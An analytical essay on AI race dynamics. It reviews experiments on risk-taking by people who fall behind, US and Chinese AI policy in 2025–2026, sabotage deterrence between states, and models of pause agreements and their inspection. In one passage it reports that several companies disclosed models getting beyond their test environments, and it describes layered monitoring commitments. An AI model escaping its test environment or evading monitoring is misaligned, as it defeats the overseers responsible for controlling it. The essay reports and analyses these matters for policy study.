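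## Experiments with people who fall behind in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han paired people online and asked each pair to play two companies racing to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the rival did:

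| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 point | 0.6 points |
| Unsafe | 2.4 points | 2 points |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20 percent chance of ending, so the average race lasted nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Tied players split the prize.

Choosing Unsafe was risky only for a player who won or tied, because that player could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

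### The planned tests found no effect

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. But both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time.

They also expected attitudes to risk to affect how people played in the race. Before it began, each participant picked one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. These picks did not predict how they played.

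The first result is surprising, because the difference in risk should have mattered to anyone trying to earn money. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 points on average, and two who always chose Unsafe about 7. Perhaps many participants cared more about winning than about a small payment, or did not work out the odds. Either way, they did not behave like the players in the formal models, who calculate carefully.

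Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, after a revised model predicted a clearer difference at low risk. This group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than the earlier groups in a simple comparison. But 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the earlier groups. The difference in Unsafe choices was not significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

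### Did falling behind make people less safe?

The claim in the paper's title comes from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned. They applied logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a choice change with the circumstances, to 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

The strongest predictor was the rival's last move, with a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8 (e^0.607). That would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent.

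The evidence about falling behind is much weaker. In one full version of the regression, which adjusted for each player's first-round choice, being ahead reduced Unsafe play, with a coefficient of −0.296 for each step of lead. The p-value of 0.048 was only just below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Without that adjustment, the coefficient was −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113).

Both figures also apply only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients from the first version gives estimates for the other situations:

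| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −26% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +23% |

After choosing Unsafe, players who were ahead were more likely to choose it again than players who were behind. Participants chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time overall, so the bottom two rows probably cover more than half of all decisions. In simpler regressions that estimate a single effect across all situations, being ahead is also associated with slightly more Unsafe play, but the association is not statistically significant.

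Winners chose Unsafe more often on average than losers because the rules guarantee it. Every player gets one step per round plus half a step for each Unsafe choice, so the winner is always the one who chose Unsafe more often. This difference therefore doesn't count against the title.

A participant could fall behind only by choosing Safe more often than their rival, so a player's position partly reflects how cautious they already were. This makes it hard to say that falling behind "drives" anything. It could also hide a real effect, if cautious people fell behind and then became somewhat less cautious. An experimenter would have to put some players behind at random to separate the effect of being behind from the caution players started with. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their regressions do not establish causes.

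Players who were behind also had a reason to choose Unsafe besides catching up. It earned them 1.4 points more per round, and the loser bore no risk. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, losing narrowly could earn more than winning. For example, if one player always chooses Unsafe and the other does so in every round but the first, the second player loses by half a step after nine rounds and keeps 16.6 points, while the winner earns 11.8 on average after allowing for the risk.

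The title is therefore stronger than the evidence. The experiment better supports the idea that people copy a rival's unsafe behavior, though that is also uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned a type of regression that allows some pairs to be more inclined to choose Unsafe than others. In that type of regression, the effect of the rival's last move was smaller, and neither it nor the effect of position quite reached significance (p = 0.057 and p = 0.064).

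If states copied each other in this way, a leading state's carelessness could matter more than the size of its lead. Fernández Domingos and Han show that copying could keep unsafe play going, using a further model in which strategies that earn more become more common. When players respond strongly to earnings, the model predicts almost no Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90 percent, but the researchers observed 56 percent. The model fits the data best when players hardly respond to earnings, so it does little to explain why participants chose as they did.

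### Weightlifters take more risk just behind the leaders

Professional weightlifting gives clearer evidence that people take more risk when they are behind. A lifter has six attempts and announces the weight before each one. A heavier weight scores higher but is more likely to end in failure, so the announced weight shows how much risk the lifter is willing to take. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 lifters at Olympic Games and at world and European championships from 1990 to 2006.

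Lifters took the least risk when they were in first place. They announced heavier weights as their rank fell to sixth and lighter ones as it fell further, and below seventeenth place they took no more risk than when they were leading. This pattern resembles the formal models' prediction that a moderate gap is the most dangerous.

The biggest differences between neighboring ranks were between first and second, where the gold medal was at stake, and between third and fourth, where winning any medal was at stake. Lifters also announced 1.2 kilograms more than usual if the rival above was close and the one below was far away, and 1.2 kilograms less in the opposite case.

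Genakos and Pagliero could compare the same lifter at different stages of one competition. A lifter's rank typically changed by several places during a competition, partly because any lift might fail. The pattern therefore can't simply come from bolder people being ranked lower, which makes this study better evidence about the effect of position than the AI race experiment.

The extra risk was small, though. Lifters in sixth place announced about 1.8 kilograms more than they would have in first. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so being sixth added about 2 percentage points to the risk of failure. A state that staked a national program on a long shot would be taking a far larger risk.

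### Does the size of the gap matter?

*Strategic risk-taking in dynamic contests* (Usvitskiy, 2022) tested the choice of risk more directly in a laboratory experiment. People competed over several rounds for a single prize by choosing among lotteries with different levels of risk. They tended to choose riskier lotteries when behind and safer ones when ahead, as theory predicted. Unlike the weightlifters, they did not seem to respond to the size of the gap.

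The prizes may explain the difference. In a winner-take-all contest, someone far behind has nothing to lose by taking a risk. But a weightlifter in fifteenth place, who is unlikely to win a medal, can still drop to eighteenth by failing a lift.

Results from other contests are mixed. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* tested whether professional teams took more risk when they were behind after the first of two stages, and did not find that they did. People may also take more risk when a rival is close behind them. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (2024) found that pressure from rivals both above and below led competitors in the bench press, another weightlifting event, to attempt heavier weights. This conflicts with Genakos and Pagliero's finding that lifters announced lower weights when they had a close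 rival below and none close above.

The results also depend on who takes part. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, ran investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were doing badly took more risk when they were ranked against others, even if their pay did not depend on the ranking. Students responded only when they could win a prize for doing better than others. Officials who have spent their careers comparing their country with its rivals may be more like the professionals. If so, a public claim of superiority could affect them even when nothing material has changed.

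### Do people give up when they are far behind?

A leading state may hope that its rival will stop competing if the lead is large enough. Experiments on patent races, in which firms spend money to be first with an invention, offer some evidence on whether this happens. They measure how much people invest rather than how much risk they take, so they can't show whether a trailing side gambles.

In *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), Zizzo found that leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. Neither side came to dominate as the gap widened, although theory had predicted that one would.

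Unlike the AI race experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) gave some players a head start. In 470 races among 94 people, each player could invest 0, 1 or 2 points per round until someone reached 16. A player's investment counted for more if the rival also invested. Players who began ahead won about 95 percent of the time. Players invested most when they were level, at about 1.7 points per round, compared with about 1.5 for leaders and 0.9 for followers.

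In theory, a follower two or more points behind should have invested nothing. The average of 0.9 includes players only one point behind, for whom investing could make sense, but it suggests that many people kept investing when they should have stopped. Continuing was cheap because even the largest investment cost only 20 Canadian cents. A government that has to find billions for a failing program may give up sooner, or pride may keep it going.

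### From individuals to states

All of these experiments and sports differ from an AI race between states in who bears the danger. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, a player who always chose Safe was completely protected, even if their rival was reckless. A state can't get that protection from a shared risk by being careful. Shared risk could make people less careful, because their own caution does less to keep them safe, or more careful, because their mistakes would harm others. An experiment with only private risk can't show which effect is stronger.

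The stakes were also small. Participants received a fixed £2 and a bonus of at most £5 for about 20 minutes' work. People who gamble with a few pounds for fun may be very cautious when a country's survival is at stake, or they may take desperate risks to avoid a national defeat that they would not take to avoid losing a game.

Each participant decided alone, within two minutes, and could see exactly how far ahead or behind they were. National leaders have advisers and months to think, but they often don't know the size of the gap. American officials misjudged the gap in 1949 and again in the late 1950s. Advisers may correct a leader's mistakes, or they may all share the same false belief.

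Role-playing games add groups and shared dangers, but researchers have much less control over them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) discusses 43 games in which participants played governments and AI companies racing to develop transformative AI. The players often split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. The companies tended to stress safety to governments but give it lower priority internally.

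These are the recollections of the people who ran the games, which were not controlled experiments. One purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so players may have expected a crisis and helped to create one. No real lives were at stake, either. But unlike the laboratory races, the games let the losing side attack the leader instead of trying to overtake it.

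## How leading and trailing states now handle AI risk

Formal models predict that a state with a comfortable lead will usually avoid risks, while a hostile rival that is somewhat behind may take them. Governments' actions in 2025 and 2026 fit this prediction poorly. The clearest official argument for accepting AI risk came from the United States, and there is little public evidence that China is committing heavily to a dangerous effort that is unlikely to succeed.

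### The Pentagon's case for moving fast

In the Department of War's AI strategy, which he sent to senior leaders on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race for the foreseeable future and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The strategy doesn't define alignment. The word usually means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it, but in a memo about managing a bureaucracy it could also mean agreement between offices.

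The memo orders the armed forces to have the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing which models to buy. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and told them to weigh risks "as if we were at war." A new board meets every month and can waive any requirement that is not set by law.

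These orders cover combat as well as office software. One of the seven main projects is to develop AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Project leaders must report monthly on how fast they deploy. The public text contains no comparable requirement to measure errors or accidents, though the strategy also has classified annexes.

Hegseth also ordered new contracts to allow "any lawful use" of AI models, which rules out the limits some companies place on military customers. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic is challenging the label in court. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs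 Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

### Empty posts in the oversight offices

The Pentagon runs a program called Responsible AI to make its AI systems safe and trustworthy. An October 14, 2026 GAO audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, found problems with the program's staffing and coordination. The Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

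According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, officials did not expect to fill the vacancies during a reorganization. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. During that gap, Air Force officials setting up their own oversight had trouble getting advice from other parts of the department. As of April 2026, 29 of the program's 64 planned tasks were incomplete.

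GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each. Four respondents reported no requirements that matched the Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). But nine of the ten had set up an oversight body or started to. Ten examples can't represent the 378 AI uses that the Pentagon had reported by February.

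The ten vacancies look more like neglect than a calculated risk. The council stopped meeting about a year before Hegseth's strategy, and officials blamed other work. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations. Responsible AI is also supposed to speed up adoption, because people hesitate to use systems they don't trust, so even a department that had carefully traded safety for speed would have had a reason to fill the posts.

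The cuts at the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, by contrast, were deliberate. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He cited efficiency and savings of $300 million a year. Staffing later partly recovered. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee 173 weapon programs. Staff told GAO they had to cover more programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The cuts affected weapons of every kind, so they are evidence of the department's attitude to testing in general, not to AI in particular.

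### Why would a leader take the risk?

American officials may not think their lead is comfortable. Dotterrer's article for the Modern War Institute treats the 30-day target as a response to how fast ideas spread. If rivals can reproduce a breakthrough within weeks, the advantage goes to whoever puts it into service first, and every week of testing gives rivals time to catch up. On this view, the United States is ahead in AI models but may be level or behind in adopting them. Formal models predict that nearly level rivals will cut corners if small leads decide the race.

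This argument is stronger for software that staff can correct while using it than for weapons. Skipping two months of tests brings a weapon into service two months sooner, but a fault those tests would have caught could remain for years.

The risks that Hegseth accepted may also be smaller than those in the formal models. If a new AI model drafts a bad memo, an officer can rewrite it, and the department learns something about the AI model. Accepting many small failures in return for steady improvement is different from betting on an unlikely success. But the same rule applies to agents that help plan strikes, where one error can kill many people.

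A third explanation is that the United States does not act as a single player. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months when they race, but would take 69 if one rule set the pace for all three to maximize their joint payoff. These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The model includes no foreign rival, so competition at home could keep American companies racing even if China were years behind.

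### Voluntary checks at home

The US government also became more cautious in some respects during 2026. On June 2 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release. Seventeen months earlier he had revoked President Biden's AI order, which set requirements for developers, and PPC Land calls the change a full circle. Senator Mark Warner welcomed it but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026). Outsiders can't easily judge the review because the government kept its framework confidential. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

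Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. It is a two-page voluntary promise by American companies and involves no other state. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each developer should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee the whole system.

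The Accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the Accord's terms as "police yourselves." The companies also promised to keep their models from breaking into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models got beyond their test environments. So some of the best-documented failures of control come from the leading state, perhaps because its models are more capable or because its companies disclose more.

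The outside audits could make models safer, but the Accord sets no limit on speed, and Gan finds in his model of competing companies that it would not slow the race. In that model, even requiring every company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 percent, while slowing all of them down under a common rule would lower it to 4 percent. The 75 percent is an input from a pessimistic scenario, so only the comparison between policies is informative.

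### Chinese rules and safeguards

China's binding rules are in some ways stricter than American ones. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require a security assessment for chatbots that could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden test questions. Much of this concerns political content and public order. The government's second *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2025, discusses the danger of losing control of AI, but companies don't have to follow it. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made voluntary safety commitments that resemble the American Accord.

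Some Chinese models have weak safeguards against dangerous uses. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated company network. The American models ran with their filters off, so the test did not compare safeguards. Moonshot was also about to publish Kimi K3's parameters. Anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards, so even strong ones might not have lasted long.

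Moonshot's weak safeguards could be part of a gamble to catch up with its American rivals, the result of a shortage of money and chips, or a sign that preventing hacking was not a priority. The gamble is the least convincing explanation, because leaving out a filter does almost nothing to help a company build a better model. If scarce resources were the reason, richer Chinese companies should have much better safeguards, but nobody seems to have tested this systematically. Different priorities fit the known facts best, because Chinese companies do filter political content, which the government requires them to do.

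Publishing a capable model's parameters is riskier, since the developer can't take them back. But it serves the ordinary commercial purpose of attracting users and outside developers, and American companies have done it too.

A real gamble, such as a rushed attempt to let AI systems improve themselves with little supervision, would more likely take place inside a company or a military laboratory. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence." China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports this view because it concentrates on spreading AI through industry and public services. However, the plan is incomplete evidence, because the Chinese company DeepSeek has long named artificial general intelligence as its goal and a secret program would not appear in published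 plans.

### What Chinese military writers say about control

Many Chinese military writers worry about giving too much control to machines. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI. The writers doubted that current systems were reliable enough for war, and some feared that these systems could escalate a conflict. They also have a political reason to stress control, since the Communist Party insists on commanding the armed forces and autonomous weapons weaken that command.

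The article in the Chinese military's newspaper that Ruzic describes is less reassuring. It treated human review as a weakness and proposed attacking while Western forces wait for it. An army that plans to exploit this delay may be tempted to shorten its own reviews. Journal articles are also a poor guide to what equipment the armed forces buy.

Nuclear weapons would provide the clearest test of whether a state will gamble with a shared risk because it is behind. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues warn that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. A state that fears a surprise attack could use automation to make sure it can retaliate, but a false alarm might then start a nuclear war.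 China is not publicly known to have automated its launch decisions.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A trailing state can also try to hold the leader back. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, rivals could corrupt its training runs through cyberattacks. If that failed, they could attack its power supply or bomb its data centers.

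Hendrycks and colleagues think states can already make such threats, because data centers are large and hard to protect. They want states to make the threats more stable by explaining what would provoke an attack and building data centers away from cities.

The proposal could make a trailing state less likely to gamble on unsafe AI, because falling behind is less alarming if it can still stop the leader at the last moment. But attacking a nuclear-armed rival's data centers is also a gamble, since it exposes both states to the risk of war.

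Critics doubt that threats of sabotage would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made this case in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for a visible attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so the attacker must act on a forecast. American analysts misjudged the timing of the Soviet bomb by years, and AI may be harder to observe. Rendall and colleagues note that states cannot count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. A state could therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

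A defender of the proposal could answer that the first steps are mild. A state that is unsure can start with spying and small cyberattacks, and commercial developers employ many people whom a foreign agency might recruit. Mild steps are easier to justify under uncertainty, but mild sabotage may achieve little. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. An AI developer can keep copies of its models elsewhere in case a data center fails.

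The leading state may also be better at cyberattacks, the mildest kind of sabotage. In the July tests, the best American models were much better than Kimi K3 at exploiting software flaws. China has skilled human hackers, but if a trailing state's cyberattacks stopped working, it would have to choose between accepting defeat and using missiles.

### Spending a lead on safety

The leading state could use part of its lead to slow down and make its AI safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026 and set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The plan includes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The usual objection to such plans is that a government that restrains its own companies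 gives up its lead.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a leader could halt completely before its rival caught up. In the model, the rival advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts, the rival has less left to learn as the gap narrows, so its progress slows.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. The leader is 60 points ahead. The follower gains 10 points a month, of which 8 come from learning and 2 from its own research. At a steady 10 points a month, it would draw level with a halted leader in six months. But by the time the gap has shrunk to 30 points, learning adds only 4 points a month, and near the end it adds almost nothing. Catching up takes

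ln(1 + 8/2) / (8/60) ≈ 12 months

Gan also gives 12 months as the time a follower needs to catch up with a leader that starts six months ahead, but this figure is an assumption of the model, not a finding. Gan took both numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked backward to calculate how much of the follower's progress must initially come from learning from the leader. The result was 81 percent, but nobody has measured the actual share. If it were 50 percent, the simple formula would give a catch-up time of only about eight months for the same lead.

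A short halt might reduce the lead only slightly in the long run. In the example, a three-month halt would shrink the gap from 60 points to 35. If the leader then returned to its old speed, the gap would grow back to about 49 points within six months, because a closer follower has less to learn. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days should reduce the lead less than this, since companies could continue other research in the meantime.

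Slowing the leader down can also raise the total risk if the follower keeps racing. Gan found this when testing two domestic rules that lower the risk from the leader's own AI. Both rules slow the leader mainly in the last and most dangerous stages, where the follower can then catch up. Gan assumes the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader, so a second program at that level adds a lot of danger. A leader that wanted to go slowly would do better to spread the delay over the whole period.

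### Agreements that run out of time

A joint pause would avoid this problem, but the United States and China are far from agreeing to one. In February 2026 both endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in favor of secure and trustworthy AI, but it contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). At the same summit Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said "we totally reject global governance of AI," as quoted by Common Dreams.

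The AI Futures Project has nevertheless described how a pause might work. In its "Plan A", the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its chips, and inspectors count them and audit the data centers.

Gan points out that such a pause gets harder to enforce over time. Both sides keep adding chips, so a state that cheats later can advance faster. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. After one year of pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months.

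Inspectors therefore have less and less time to catch a cheat. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each state and a race is worth 1. A state that cheats successfully gets 3.2, but if inspectors catch it in time, the other side resumes work and both get 1. If p is the chance that inspectors catch it in time, cheating does not pay when

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

This requires p to be at least 32 percent. More intensive monitoring finds cheating sooner but costs more, and neither state will accept a cost above the 1.5 points it gains from the agreement. At Gan's assumed cost, the most monitoring both states would accept raises p to 32 percent only if inspectors have at least 6.9 months to find cheating. After 18.9 months, the follower's catch-up time falls below that.

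The first four rows of the table are Gan's results. The last is a calculation from Gan's formulas, with one assumption changed.

| Assumption | How long both states have reason to comply |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both also carry out the same verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | not at all |
| The trailing state expects 40 percent of the control that AI brings, instead of 50 | about 3 months |

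None of these periods comes close to Plan A's five years. The exact dates mean little, because Gan made up the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. A follower that cheated would overtake the leader during the freeze, but in Gan's calculations the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after resuming work. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. Still, with a 32 percent chance of detection, cheating would go undetected about two times in three, and a government that feared total defeat would probably not accept those odds.

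The benefit of a longer pause is just as uncertain. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both states race. It falls to 29 percent if only the leader pauses for 12 months and to 27 percent if both do, so an agreement to pause together lowers the risk only slightly more in the first year. With a joint pause of 24 months, the chance is 7 percent if the danger ends when the first state reaches the most advanced AI, but 79 percent if the other state's program remains dangerous until it reaches that level too.

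A lead both helps and hurts such an agreement. It helps by giving inspectors time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, which would be too fast for the main example to work and is an argument for keeping chip controls during a pause. But a pause also keeps the trailing state in second place, and the last row of the table suggests how much this could matter. A state that expects to come off slightly worse gains less from restraint and more from cheating, so the leader might have to offer it something beyond the pause, such as a guaranteed share of the benefits of advanced AI.
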